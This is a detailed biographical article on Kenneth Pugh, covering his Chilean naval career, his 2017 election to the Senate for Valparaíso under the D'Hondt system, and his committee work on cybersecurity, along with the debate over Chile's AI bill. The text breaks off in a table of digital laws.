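# Kenneth Pugh: from Chilean naval officer to senator for Valparaíso

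## Naval training, technical posts and high command, 1979–2014

Kenneth Pugh Olavarría is a retired vice admiral of the Chilean Navy who trained as a weapons engineer. He served for 35 years and spent much of that time working on electronics, information systems and intelligence. He later entered politics and represented the Valparaíso Region in the Senate of Chile from March 2018 to March 2026, where he worked largely on cybersecurity and other digital legislation.

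### Training and technical posts

Pugh, a native of Valparaíso, attended the Mackay School in neighbouring Viña del Mar and then the Arturo Prat Naval Academy, graduating as an ensign on 1 January 1979. *Senador Kenneth Pugh (República de Chile)*, a short CV from Florida International University, gives his professional title as naval weapons engineer with a specialism in electronics, but does not name the school where he qualified. Revista de Marina (2013), the Navy's professional journal, mentions in a report on a student prize that the Navy teaches electronic engineering at its own Naval Polytechnic Academy, so he most likely qualified there.

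A warship's weapons depend on a chain of electronics. Radar and sonar detect a contact. The combat system, a network of computers and consoles, merges their readings into a track, a running estimate of the contact's position and course. A fire-control system then calculates where to point the gun, or what data the missile needs before launch. Weapons and electronics engineers test and repair this equipment. They also align sensors with launchers and guns, so that a bearing measured at the masthead is the same bearing at the gun mount.

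Fitting new equipment into an old ship is the harder part of the job, because a radar from one maker has to pass data to a missile system from another. Chile did much of this work at home. Noticias FFAA Chile's *How World Navies Are Responding To Contemporary Technology Challenges* (2013) reproduces an October 2012 interview in which Pugh told the magazine *Engineering News* that the Chilean shipyard Asmar had its own integration capability and that the Navy had worked this way since the mid-1980s, on missiles, sensors and anti-submarine systems. Pugh was a junior officer when that work began.

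Electronics is the only technical specialism in the accounts of his training. No source documents training in communications, a related field covering radio, data links and ciphers, though his later intelligence post might suggest it.

He also holds a master's degree in naval and maritime sciences, specializing in strategy. It is doubtful that the degree came from the Pontifical Catholic University of Valparaíso, as some biographies state, because the FIU CV lists that university only for a diploma in finance and gives no institution for the master's. His diploma in the management of health institutions, from Andrés Bello University, makes more sense given a post he held in 2008.

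As a young officer he served in the destroyers *Almirante Latorre* and *Almirante Cochrane*, the frigate *Condell*, the missile boat *Chipana* and the sail training ship *Esmeralda*. The fleet was ageing, with many British ships, and gave a weapons engineer plenty of work. Kouyoumdjian Inglis's *The Chilean Navy as a case study in the value and performance* (2018) describes a decline in Chilean naval power that began with the economic crisis of the 1930s and ended only with the fleet renewal of the 2000s. Kouyoumdjian Inglis, a reserve officer on active service from 1986 to 1994, was himself gunnery officer in a Leander-class frigate and then in a former Royal Navy destroyer.

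The biographies list most of Pugh's technical posts ashore by title, without dates. He was project manager of a programme called "Olimpo" and head of the group that implemented a system called SALINO. The biographies do not explain either name, so it is unclear what the two projects delivered.

Pugh also headed the analysis section of the Navy's armaments directorate and was deputy chief of its tactical training centre. He led what the biographies call the "ITO" in Israel. In Chilean contracting, those letters usually stand for *inspección técnica de obras*, the client's team that checks a supplier's work against the contract before the client accepts it. If that is the meaning here, Pugh was the Navy's inspector at an Israeli supplier. Israel had sold Chile missile boats, though nothing ties his office to a particular purchase.

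### Ship commands, Canada and the naval hospital

His first command, in 1997, was the missile boat *Papudo*, a small, fast vessel heavily armed for its size with anti-ship missiles. He took command of the anti-submarine frigate *Ministro Zenteno* in 2002 and the destroyer *Blanco Encalada* in 2003. The *Blanco Encalada* was then the flagship, the ship from which the fleet's commander directs the others. He presumably held some of the undated technical posts between 1997 and 2002.

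The *Blanco Encalada* was among the last of the old ships. By 2012 a frigate carried the name, and the Navy had bought all eight of its frigates second-hand from the Dutch and the British.

After 2003 Pugh's posts were on land. In 2004 and 2005 he was defence attaché in Canada, the officer at an embassy who deals with the host country's armed forces. He set up Chile's first defence attaché office in Ottawa. Another Chilean captain was serving there as attaché when Pugh returned to Canada for a ceremony in 2011.

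Pugh was chief of staff of the Fourth Naval Zone, in the far north, from 2006 to 2007. In 2008 he became director of the Naval Hospital in Viña del Mar, a post that fits his diploma in health management. He was the first director without a medical degree. On 15 December that year he moved to the directorate of social welfare, which looks after sailors and their families. Much of its work concerns housing. When the Navy opened 80 flats for enlisted personnel in Santiago in January 2011, a later director, Commodore Pablo Müller, presented them.

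### Ranks and zones

Two weeks into the welfare job, on 30 December 2008, Pugh became a commodore. The rank lies between captain and rear admiral, and officers can skip it. In December 2012, the Navy promoted four commodores and five captains to rear admiral on the same day, and its commander-in-chief welcomed all nine into the body of general officers, as Revista de Marina reported. So a commodore, like a captain, is still a senior officer and not yet a general officer. Above the rear admirals are the vice admirals, and above them is a single admiral, who commands the Navy. Armada de Chile's *comunicado alto mando armada 2021* (2020) lists one admiral at the top of the 2021 high command and vice admirals in charge of the directorates general, the Navy's largest departments.

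President Michelle Bachelet made Pugh a rear admiral on 18 June 2009, less than six months after his previous promotion. Admiral Edmundo González took command of the Navy on the same day. González had graduated four years before Pugh and had a partly similar career, serving in the *Esmeralda* and the *Chipana* and at the headquarters of the Fourth Naval Zone, according to the profile of him in Revista de Marina.

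With the new rank, Pugh took command of that same Fourth Naval Zone. The Navy divides the country into zones, each under a commander-in-chief with a headquarters in a port: the First in Valparaíso, the Second in Talcahuano, the Third in Punta Arenas, the Fourth in Iquique and, since December 2009, the Fifth in Puerto Montt. Much of a zone's work has little to do with war. Its ships and aircraft search for missing boats, supply islands and evacuate the sick, which supports Kouyoumdjian Inglis's remark that the Navy spends a good part of its time on maritime services.

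The Fourth Naval Zone also borders Peru. Its commander meets his Peruvian counterpart in regular talks meant to build confidence between the two navies. Revista de Marina's *Noticiario* (2011) covered the eighteenth round, held in Iquique in August 2011. By then Pugh had left the post and Rear Admiral Jorge Cruz commanded the zone.

### Intelligence and the First Naval Zone, 2010–2012

The order of Pugh's posts over the next three years is unclear. In one common version of his career, he became director of naval intelligence in 2010, took over the First Naval Zone on 2 December 2011, and returned to intelligence in 2012. That version also has him becoming a vice admiral and then director general of personnel, all in the same year. The FIU CV has him moving from intelligence in 2010 to personnel in 2012, and omits the First Naval Zone.

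The news pages of Revista de Marina allow a check, because they record who attended which ceremony and in what capacity.

On 17 February 2011 Pugh reported to the public on the Navy's part in rebuilding Robinson Crusoe Island, in the Juan Fernández archipelago, after the earthquake and tsunami of February 2010. Revista de Marina (2011) gave his title as acting (*subrogante*) commander-in-chief of the First Naval Zone. His report covered the logistics. The island has only one place where a landing barge can run ashore, so the transport *Aquiles* was to serve as a floating warehouse while two barges ferried 3,300 tonnes of cargo to the beach in three weeks.

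Revista de Marina's *Noticiario* (2011) shows that Rear Admiral Cristián de la Maza commanded the zone by 13 May. Pugh was director of naval intelligence when he attended the unveiling of a Chilean naval memorial in Québec on 26 May and took part in staff and intelligence talks with the Peruvian navy in Valparaíso in late June (Revista de Marina, 2011). Little else about his intelligence work is public.

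He then took over the First Naval Zone in his own right. According to Revista de Marina (2012), the Navy held his promotion ceremony on 29 December 2011 and made De la Maza a vice admiral at the same time. (De la Maza became undersecretary of defence on 11 March 2018, the day Pugh entered the Senate.) Biographies credit Pugh's promotion to President Sebastián Piñera and date it to 2012, which is compatible with the December ceremony because that ceremony was for the coming year's high command.

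Pugh was commanding the zone in late January 2012. He still held the post on 9 May, when he gave a talk on Valparaíso as a heritage port (Revista de Marina, 2012). *Engineering News* identified him as the zone's commander in October, although the interview may have taken place earlier.

This leaves very little room for a second term at intelligence in 2012. It would also have been odd for a new vice admiral to return to a post he had held as a rear admiral. A more likely explanation is that somebody compiling his record counted his temporary command of the First Naval Zone in early 2011 as a full one. He had gone there from intelligence as a substitute and then returned. Such arrangements were routine. In January 2012, when Pugh was in charge of the zone, a captain spoke to the press as its acting commander about the rescue of a shipwrecked American yachtsman.

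The most likely order is intelligence from 2010 until about the start of December 2011, with a short period as acting zone commander in the middle, then the First Naval Zone through most of 2012, then personnel. The explanation for the apparent second term is a guess, though it fits all the dated reports. The exact date he left the zone is also unknown, but the Navy changes its high command every December, and a move in December 2012 would fit both the magazine interview and the year in the CV.

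Commanding the First Naval Zone was the most public job of Pugh's naval career. According to El Mercurio de Valparaíso's *Ramiro Navajas asumió como nuevo comandante de la Primera Zona Naval* (2020), the zone's commander also heads the Valparaíso naval garrison and can take charge of the region's armed forces in an emergency, as happened during the coronavirus pandemic. Pugh was also naval judge of Valparaíso, a post within the military justice system. Much of his other work was civic. He handed the mayor, Jorge Castro, the first "passport" for a trail of naval heritage sites that included the lighthouse at Punta Ángeles and the crypt of the heroes of Iquique, the 1879 battle that the Navy commemorates above all others. In May he gave Castro a chart of the city's historic coastlines. The region later elected him senator, although nothing suggests he was planning for that in 2012.

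### Information, personnel and retirement

The *Engineering News* interview is the best record of what Pugh thought about technology before he had a political reason to talk about it. "Our number one challenge is information technology," he said, and he meant more than computers. The Chilean Navy was studying the United States Navy's idea of information dominance, which combines every kind of information, including intelligence and code-breaking. It wanted to learn from the Americans without copying them. Pugh gave the example of spare parts, which a navy does not have to keep in stock if it knows exactly what it needs and can get it quickly.

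He also worried about dependence on suppliers. The second-hand frigates were due for their mid-life refits, in which a navy typically replaces computers, sensors and weapons, and Pugh wanted open systems that Chilean engineers could connect to equipment they already had. As a vice admiral, he told a magazine that the knowledge the Navy needed included the source code of its software. Without the code, a navy has to go back to the manufacturer for every change.

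The other problem he raised was that mining and fishing companies were hiring away the Navy's best staff, who took their knowledge with them.

His next post, as director general of personnel, put him in charge of that problem. The directorate is one of those the Navy usually reserves for vice admirals. There is no record of how he dealt with the losses to private industry. The only dated account of him in the job is from 25 October 2013, when he presided over the graduation of new naval reserve officers at the Naval Academy (*Vicealmirante José Miguel Romero asume como Jefe del Estado Mayor Conjunto*, Revista de Marina, 2013).

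Pugh finished his duties at the end of 2013, aged 54, and formally retired in 2014. The timing was ordinary, as the Navy retires a group of admirals each year to make room for promotions. Eight had left in December 2012. He then joined Fundación Piensa, a regional think tank.

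## The 2017 election: how an independent with few votes won a seat

### From Fundación Piensa to the RN ticket

After leaving the Navy, Pugh joined Fundación Piensa, a policy institute concerned with the Valparaíso Region. The FIU CV lists no post or publication at the foundation, so it is unclear how much he did there. Joining at least kept him involved in regional affairs after he had commanded the First Naval Zone.

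In 2017 Pugh ran for the Senate as an independent, in a list place that belonged to Renovación Nacional (RN). His running mate was Francisco Chahuán, the region's sitting RN senator. How the two came to run together is unclear, but the political climate may have helped. Bunker's *La elección de 2017 y el fraccionamiento del sistema de partidos* identifies polarization, two large corruption scandals and a new electoral system as the themes of that year's election. RN may have seen a retired vice admiral with no party history as a useful candidate at such a moment, though this is only a guess.

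Pugh's platform is just as unclear. Press reports on the race focus on money, seats and better-known candidates. He may have campaigned on cybersecurity, since he had called information technology the Navy's main challenge in 2012 and later specialised in digital law in the Senate, but nothing from the campaign confirms this.

El Mercurio de Valparaíso's *Chahuán y Allende* (2018) reported the campaign spending that candidates had declared by early February 2018, before the electoral service finished auditing their accounts. Pugh declared 123 million pesos and Chahuán 352 million, the most in the region. The article's text has Pugh spending almost a third less than Chahuán, but by its figures he spent about a third as much. Chahuán spent mostly on radio spots and on printing his magazine, *Rindo Cuenta*. He also paid for a campaign anthem and for shows by the production company of the singer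 Leo Rey.

### Five seats under new rules

Until 2017 Chile elected its Congress under the binominal system, in which every constituency had two seats. The Valparaíso Region had two Senate constituencies. A coalition with just over a third of the vote was guaranteed one seat, but it needed about twice its main rival's vote to win both, so in most places the two big coalitions won one seat each. Mauricio Morales, a political scientist at the University of Talca, told El Mercurio de Valparaíso that the winners in Valparaíso were generally incumbents with a lot of money to spend.

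Law 20.840 replaced this with proportional representation. The region became a single constituency with five senators, who serve eight-year terms. The electoral court's annual report, *Memoria 2017* (Tribunal Calificador de Elecciones, 2018), lists among the reform's aims making votes more equal in value, letting smaller political currents into Congress and making results less predictable. The law also let each list run one candidate more than there were seats, so a list in Valparaíso could have six names, which left room for newcomers. For the five seats, 29 people competed and had to campaign across all 38 of the region's municipalities.

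Having more seats in a district lowered the share of the vote that guaranteed a coalition one of them. According to Arellano (2020), this share fell from 33.4 per cent to between 25.1 per cent in districts with three seats and 11.2 per cent in districts with eight. With *n* seats, a list is certain to win one if it has more than 1/(*n* + 1) of the vote. For Valparaíso's five Senate seats, that is one-sixth, or 16.7 per cent. To shut out a list with more than a sixth of the vote, its rivals would need more than a sixth behind each of the five seats, which would bring the total to more than 100 per cent.

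Parties can pool their votes by forming a pact, which runs a joint list. According to the court's report, the reform kept incentives for parties to group together. After the 2025 election, according to Fundación Jaime Guzmán (2025), politicians such as Pablo Longueira blamed the right's disappointing results on its refusal to run in a single pact, an arrangement the D'Hondt method tends to reward.

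In 2017 the main right-wing parties ran together in Valparaíso as Chile Vamos, a pact that included RN and the more conservative UDI. The centre-left split, with the Socialists and the PPD on one list and the Christian Democrats on another. The Frente Amplio, a new left-wing coalition, had its own list.

An independent could stand alone in such a race by collecting signatures from enough eligible sponsors. The electoral service rejected Marcela Aranda, who wanted to run for the Senate in the Maule Region, because she had too few, and she took her case to the court. An independent could also accept a place from a party inside a pact, as Pugh did, and remain independent in law. The authorities checked this status and objected to Claudio Novoa, a candidate for the lower house in the south, because his papers described him as an independent while he was still on a party's register.

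### How the votes became seats

Voters in Chile mark the name of one candidate, but the vote counts first for that candidate's list. The D'Hondt method divides each list's total by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the seats to the highest results. Invented round numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose that four lists compete for five seats:

| List | Votes | Divided by 2 | Divided by 3 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
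| A | 240,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 | 2 |
| B | 190,000 | 95,000 | 63,333 | 2 |
| C | 100,000 | 50,000 | 33,333 | 1 |
| D | 70,000 | 35,000 | 23,333 | 0 |

The five highest numbers are 240,000, 190,000, 120,000, 100,000 and 95,000, so Lists A and B take two seats each and C takes one. List A would have needed more than 285,000 votes for a third seat, because a third of its total had to exceed the 95,000 that gave List B its second seat.

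The actual seats were distributed the same way. Chile Vamos won two, for Chahuán and Pugh, and the Socialist and PPD list won two, for Isabel Allende and Ricardo Lagos Weber. Juan Ignacio Latorre won the fifth, becoming the Frente Amplio's only senator, and the Christian Democrats won none.

Pugh got one of Chile Vamos's two seats because Chilean law repeats the D'Hondt division inside the pact, this time between parties. An independent's votes count towards the party that put him forward, and candidates' individual totals decide only which of a party's candidates take its seats. If the pact's seats had gone to the two candidates with the most votes, he would probably have lost.

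Chahuán won 150,031 votes, the most in the region and about twice as many as the runner-up. Pugh won a little over 14,000. Together they gave RN at least 164,000 votes. To take the pact's second seat from RN, the UDI's candidates needed more than half that total, or 82,000 votes, between them, and they evidently fell short. Their best-known candidate, Andrea Molina, a sitting member of the lower house, cannot have won much more than 75,000 votes, since nobody but Chahuán did.

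So RN won both seats, and the second went to Pugh, its next candidate after Chahuán. Chahuán won more than nine-tenths of the votes behind that figure of 82,000, which would still have been 75,000 without Pugh's votes.

Molina almost certainly received more votes than Pugh but lost. She already held a seat in Congress and spent 231 million pesos, nearly twice as much as he did. Her votes counted toward the Chile Vamos list's total and so helped win the seat that Pugh took. The Christian Democrats Ignacio Walker, a sitting senator, and Aldo Cornejo, a member of the lower house, may well have outpolled Pugh too, but they lost because their list did not win a seat.

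### A weak personal mandate

Chileans call it *arrastre*, or dragging, when a popular candidate pulls a less popular one into Congress. Morales offered Pugh as a possible example when he explained to El Mercurio how candidates could now win with little money.

The criticism is easy to understand, since Pugh won an eight-year term with a very small share of the vote. That share can only be estimated here, from the lower-house results. In one of the region's two districts, according to El Mercurio de Valparaíso's *Exautoridades analizan las razones de su fracaso en las parlamentarias* (2017), 8,009 votes came to 2.52 per cent, which implies a total of about 318,000. If the other district, which also had eight seats, was of similar size, about 640,000 people voted in the region. Pugh would then have had a little over 2 per cent of the vote and Chahuán about 23 per cent.

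A shortage of money doesn't obviously explain Pugh's low vote either. He spent nearly 8,800 pesos per vote, against about 2,300 for Chahuán. Latorre won his seat after declaring only 32 million pesos in total. The state offered candidates 1,052 pesos per vote towards unpaid campaign bills, which would have covered about an eighth of Pugh's spending.

Defenders of the system reply that it is supposed to count votes for the list. Chahuán won far more votes than he needed for one seat. If the surplus had elected nobody, his 150,000 supporters would have had one senator, the same as Latorre's much smaller following. Under D'Hondt, each of RN's two seats represents 82,000 votes, more than any candidate except Chahuán won personally.

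Candidates on the left could also win seats with few personal votes. Diego Ibáñez of the Frente Amplio won the last of eight lower-house seats in the region's inland district with about 9,000 votes, less than 3 per cent. He said his victory proved that a campaign was more than a marketing exercise.

The reply is a good defence of Chile Vamos's two seats, but a less convincing one of who filled them. A Chilean ballot has no box for a list or a party, so people who voted for Chahuán could not indicate whether they also wanted Pugh or would have preferred Molina. Chahuán campaigned heavily on his own name, and some of his supporters may have had no particular interest in RN. Still, seating the pact's most popular candidates instead would have given RN, with at least 164,000 votes, the same single seat as the UDI, with fewer than 82,000. Pugh's seat was legitimate under rules that everyone knew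 beforehand, but he won it through RN's votes, above all Chahuán's.

### What "independent" meant

The press often ignored the distinction between Pugh and the party that sponsored him. El Mercurio de Valparaíso put "RN" after his name when it listed the winners, and again in *Presentan nueva propuesta para el Museo Lord Cochrane*, a report on his proposal to house secure computer servers in an old fortress in Valparaíso. Radio Duna called him a senator "de RN" in a piece about Israel's exclusion from the FIDAE air show. These labels are a reasonable guide to his political leanings but poor evidence of party membership, because Chilean newspapers routinely list independents under the party that sponsored them.

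He was certainly not a party member when he stood. If his name had been on a party register, his candidacy as an independent would have been open to the same objection as Novoa's. He very likely never joined later either. When he announced in 2025 that he would not seek another term, he was still labelled "independiente-RN", which would be an odd label for a party member.

That label also fits Pugh's position in the Senate. Chilean senators organize themselves in party benches called *comités*, which independents can join without joining the party, and Pugh most likely belonged to RN's. This gave RN a second senator from the region, and it gave Pugh colleagues and a share in the Senate's business while he stayed outside the party's internal discipline.

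His independence also had a legal limit. Under Chile's constitution, nobody replaces an independent senator elected outside a party list who leaves early, but if the senator ran on a party's list, the party named in the candidacy papers chooses the successor. RN would therefore have picked the next senator if Pugh had resigned or died in office.

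## Committee posts and the Future Challenges Committee, 2018–2026

### How a committee handles a bill

The Senate's party benches divide the seats on its committees, where senators do most of their work on bills. A standing committee covers one subject, such as defence or health, and normally has five members. When a bill on that subject reaches the Senate, the committee studies it and then reports to the full chamber.

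The committee usually considers a bill twice. In the first round it hears ministers, experts and interested parties, then votes on the "idea of legislating", meaning whether Chile should have such a law at all. Senado de Chile's *A Sala proyecto que establece medidas tecnológicas de protección* (2026) describes one such vote. The Economy Committee approved a bill on technical locks for copyrighted works by four votes to none, with one abstention, and sent it to the floor before approving any particular article.

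If the full Senate agrees, it sets a deadline for amendments and the committee goes through the text article by article. A committee has most of its influence in this second round, because three of its five members can rewrite a clause and the rest of the Senate then starts from their version.

The committee chair calls the meetings, sets the agenda and runs the debate, but has one vote like every other member. These powers matter more for motions, because a bill the government is not pushing can wait for years unless a chair puts it on the agenda. When the president declares a bill urgent, the chamber has 30, 15 or 6 days to deal with it, which leaves the chair with less influence.

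### Pugh's posts

| Committee | Dates | Pugh's role |
|---|---|---|
| National Defence | From March 2018 | Member |
| Maritime Interests, Fisheries and Aquaculture | March 2018 to March 2022 | Member |
| Extreme Zones and Special Territories | Unknown | Member |
| Future Challenges, Science, Technology and Innovation | From March 2022 | Member |
| Ethics and Transparency | From April 2022 | Chair |
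| Economy | 2024, other dates unknown | Member |

His first two committees were obvious choices for a retired vice admiral from a port city. Extreme Zones, a special rather than standing committee, was also relevant to his region, because the Valparaíso Region includes Easter Island and the Juan Fernández archipelago, which Chile's constitution treats as special territories. Pugh already knew something of Juan Fernández from the Navy's rebuilding work there in 2011.

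The evidence that Pugh sat on the Economy Committee is a July 2024 speech in which the president of the Senate thanked the senators who had gone to Concepción to look into the crisis at the Huachipato steelworks (Senado de Chile, 2024). The speech lists five senators, including Pugh and the chair, Rojo Edwards. A full committee has five members, so Pugh was probably a regular member and not a stand-in.

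Ethics and Transparency is the only committee Pugh is known for certain to have chaired. It oversees senators' conduct and disclosure duties, and can penalize them for breaches. The post suggests his colleagues trusted him, but it gave him no control over the timetable of the digital bills he cared about.

### Who chaired Future Challenges

Some biographies say Pugh chaired more than one committee but do not name a second. The known dates leave little time for him to have chaired Future Challenges, the natural candidate. Guido Girardi, a doctor and senator of the centre-left PPD, led the committee until his term ended in March 2022, the month Pugh joined it. Senator Ximena Rincón was chair by August 2023, when she was due to open a youth event, according to *Programa Congreso Jóvenes Futuro 2023* (2023). Juan Antonio Coloma of the UDI was chair in November 2024, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's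 *Congreso Futuro lanza nuevo libro sobre el futuro de la niñez* (2024). *Gobernanza Anticipatoria* (2024), a book on how the Chilean state could plan for the long term, has a joint foreword by Rincón and Coloma as the chairs for 2023 and 2024.

Coloma was still in charge on 14 January 2025, when members of similar committees from other parliaments met in Santiago for a summit of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the worldwide association of parliaments. The IPU's programme, *Third World Summit of the Committees of the Future*, listed Coloma as chair of a session that morning on the ethical challenges of AI. It listed Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher at Laval University in Canada, as the speaker and Pugh as the respondent.

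No account of Pugh's remarks has come to light, and the programme shows only what the organizers planned. The summit also had a panel on clean oceans, which would have suited a former naval officer, but the organizers had Edwards chair it and gave Pugh the one on AI. This suggests that they associated him with AI more than with the sea.

This leaves two gaps in the list of chairs, one after Girardi left in 2022 and one in the last year of Pugh's term, from about March 2025. Pugh may have chaired the committee during either gap, since Chilean committees often change their chair every year. Nothing shows that he did, so "member" is the safer description.

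### Scientists in the Senate

Girardi said the idea for the committee dated from 2011 and came from conversations with the Chilean Academy of Sciences and a group of universities. His account opens the committee's book *Chile tiene Futuro desde sus Territorios* (2022), which covers its work from 2018 to 2022. In the foreword, Rincón, then president of the Senate, credited Girardi, Chahuán, herself and two former senators, Carlos Cantero and Jovino Novoa, with founding the committee.

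The committee usually works through a *mesa de expertos*, a group of specialists who meet on one subject and write a report. The 2022 book covers 15 subjects, from space policy and genomic medicine to green hydrogen. Five led to proposals for national strategies, and three led to bills on neurorights, digital platforms and the training of health students in hospitals. A committee like this influences policy mostly by persuading others, and its success rate is hard to measure.

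Its best-known product is Congreso Futuro, a science festival that began in 2011 and is open to the public. Most of the speakers are researchers and writers. The latest edition drew more than 65,000 people in person and 120 experts, including three Nobel laureates, according to Marca Chile's *Guido Girardi* (2026). Fundación Encuentros del Futuro, which helps run the festival, had more than 30 university rectors on its advisory council in 2022.

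Girardi set much of the committee's tone. In the book's introduction he called AI the first human technology its makers could no longer govern, and predicted that humans would begin colonizing Mars within 20 or 30 years. Pugh, who arrived as Girardi left, came to the same subjects from practical problems such as spare parts and source code.

### Neurorights

The committee's most famous achievement, its work on "neurorights", came before Pugh joined it. Neurorights are proposed legal protections for the brain against devices that can record or alter its activity. Rafael Yuste, a Columbia University neurobiologist and one of the idea's main promoters, sat on the committee's international advisory council.

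In October 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. Law 21.383 added a passage to the article on the right to life and to physical and mental integrity. It requires science and technology to serve people, and requires legislators to protect especially brain activity and the information that comes from it. The passage sets no rules for what the maker of a brain-reading headset may do with its customers' data. A companion bill, boletín 13.828-19, was supposed to settle such details.

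Girardi, Chahuán, Coloma, Carolina Goic and Alfonso de Urresti authored that bill. They were also the committee's five members, each from a different party. Chahuán's membership may explain why Pugh was not on the committee, since RN already had a senator there.

Pugh therefore had no part in drafting the bill, and there is no evidence that he helped prepare the constitutional reform. He was a senator when the Senate backed the reform unanimously, so if he voted, he voted in favour. The companion bill had passed to the Chamber of Deputies by the time he joined the committee, so the committee had little left to do on it.

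The main development after that was a Supreme Court ruling in August 2023. The court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data its headset had collected from Girardi, who had by then left the Senate. Pugh had no known role in the case.

### From an AI strategy to an AI bill

The committee's work on AI also began without him. In September 2019 the same five senators published *Inteligencia artificial para Chile*, a report by a group of experts that called for a national strategy. The government adopted its first national AI policy in 2021 and updated it in 2024.

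Pugh was a member by 2023, when the committee set up a much larger group. The group had more than 120 specialists, according to *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), a critique of the AI bill by two legal scholars and a mathematician at the Universidad Católica (UC). The specialists worked in five subgroups and agreed that Chile should regulate the basic principles of AI, but they also wanted it to avoid overregulation, keep new rules consistent with existing laws and help the industry grow. It is unclear which parts of this, if any, Pugh worked on.

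In the lower house, eight deputies from parties ranging from the Christian Democrats to the Communists introduced a separate motion to regulate AI and robotics, boletín 15.869-19, on 24 April 2023. *Minuta Proyecto de Ley Inteligencia Artificial y Robótica* (Facultad de Medicina UC, 2023) lists all eight. A bill from President Gabriel Boric's government, boletín 16.821-19, entered the Chamber on 7 May 2024, according to the Supreme Court's opinion on it (Poder Judicial, 2024), and Congress merged it with the deputies' motion.

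According to *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a presentation on the merged bill, the bill incorporates the Senate committee's work, European rules, and principles from UNESCO and the OECD. This is probably fair about the principles, but the experts' warning about overregulation seems to have had less effect on the first draft, which had 32 permanent articles. The government amended the text five times in the Chamber, and the version sent to the Senate had 18.

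### Four levels of risk

The bill takes the European Union's AI law as its model. The more harm a system can do, the more duties fall on those who make or use it. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) sets out the four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The bill bans these uses. They include social scoring, in which an authority or company grades people on their behaviour, and manipulation that causes harm. Real-time biometric identification in public places also falls here, with narrow exceptions.
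- **High risk.** Systems used in education, employment, health and public order are legal, but come with strict limits and extra obligations.
- **Limited risk.** The danger here is mainly that a person is misled, for instance by a chatbot that passes for a human, and the remedy is openness about what the system is.
- **No evident risk.** This covers everything else.

The risk level depends on the use. Having a language model write a job advertisement poses no evident risk, but having the same model rank the applicants involves employment decisions and is probably high risk.

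The rules would apply to suppliers, importers, distributors and organizations that use AI, including foreign ones domiciled in Chile. Fines could reach 20,000 UTM, a unit that Chile adjusts for inflation, or about 1.46 billion pesos (US$1.4 million) at December 2026 values. A fine of that size would hurt a Chilean start-up far more than a global technology company. The European law allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned uses.

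### The Universidad Católica critique

Amunátegui and colleagues published their critique in December 2025, when the bill was already in the Senate. They have two main objections.

One objection is to having a single general law on AI, which critics would replace with regulation sector by sector. AI in a hospital raises different problems from AI in a bank, and each sector already has its own rules and supervisors. A general law that ignores this can contradict the existing rules, and can be too strict for some systems and too lax for others.

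They also object to sorting risks in advance. A general-purpose model can do thousands of things, many of which its developer never thought of, so in their view nobody can classify it by function. They point to the European law, whose first draft did not account for generative AI. Under its later rules, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. They write that no model had reached that threshold in 2024 but that most would in 2025. The first claim is doubtful, because outside estimates put GPT-4 above the threshold in 2023, but an earlier date would strengthen their argument that fixed thresholds quickly become outdated. They propose dropping the risk categories and applying technical standards to the way all models are built.

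The second objection is stronger against duties on developers than against duties on users. The developer of a general model cannot know that an employer will use it to reject job applicants, but the employer does, and the bill classifies uses. Technical standards for building models would not help much in that case, since a well-built model can still be the wrong tool for choosing staff.

The first objection depends on how good Chile's sectoral supervisors are. The UC paper stresses that the country has fewer resources than the leaders in AI and weaker foundations in data protection and cybersecurity than the EU. That is a reason to keep the law simple, as the paper argues, but also a reason to doubt that every sector could write and enforce good AI rules on its own. Some of the other complaints it collects deserve some skepticism. Amazon, which sells AI services, was among the parties that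 told deputies the high-risk category was too broad.

They do see merits in the bill, including its sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision.

### Pugh's position

Pugh's view of the risk categories is unknown. No vote or statement by him on the government's bill has come to light, which is surprising for a senator so active in digital law. Part of the reason is that the bill spent most of its time in the lower house and had reached the Senate only by late 2025, a few months before he left.

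The best available evidence of Pugh's view of the government's bill is a motion he introduced with Ebensperger and colleagues in 2023. *Boletín N° 16.021-07* would make the use of AI an aggravating circumstance in a crime. It would punish misuse after the fact, whereas the government's bill imposes duties beforehand. Someone could easily support both, so the motion is weak evidence.

### A new government changes course

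José Antonio Kast became president on 11 March 2026, the day Pugh's term ended. By late August his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, was preparing to replace the whole text of Boric's bill. She called the bill "incongruent" and preferred the approach of the United States and Singapore, which puts investment and innovation first, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). A week later, Corvalán (2026) reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* that experts warned the hard part would be cutting bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

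The replacement was slow to arrive because Lincolao's draft met technical, legal and fiscal objections from the president's advisers, the finance ministry and the ministry that handles relations with Congress. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported on 4 November that one disputed measure was a tax break that would have let technology firms write off the full cost of their investments at once.

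The Future Challenges Committee, now under Edwards, stopped waiting and unanimously approved the idea of legislating in early November. It set a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments. The vote was on the old text, but it committed the senators to little because they knew the government wanted to rewrite it.

Lincolao met the deadline, filing her text on 4 December. According to Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, it would let people develop and use AI without prior authorization and concentrates on the state's own use of AI. It leaves penalties to general and sectoral laws, which partly gives the UC authors what they wanted. The tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works are still undecided.

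The Senate has not yet decided between the two approaches. If it adopts the government's text, the bill will return to the Chamber of Deputies, which passed the European-style version before the 2025 election changed its membership. The deputies can accept the new text or reject it and send the dispute to a joint committee of both houses.

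## Cybersecurity, data and AI bills, and leaving the Senate

Pugh is not known to have influenced the government's AI bill, but biographies credit him with a part in five digital laws that Congress passed between 2018 and 2024. His part could have ranged from writing a bill to voting for it. Each law's origin narrows down the possibilities, because members of Congress write the bills known as motions, while those known as messages come from the president.

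| Law | Subject | Published | Began as | Pugh's known part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.113 | Cybersecurity month | October 2018 | Motion | Promoter, probably co-author |
| 21.180 | Digital transformation of the state | November 2019 | Message | Unclear, beyond general support |
| 21.459 | Computer crime | June 2022 | Message | Spoke publicly on the subject |
| 21.663 | Cybersecurity framework | April 2024 | Message | Argued for it and explained it to companies |
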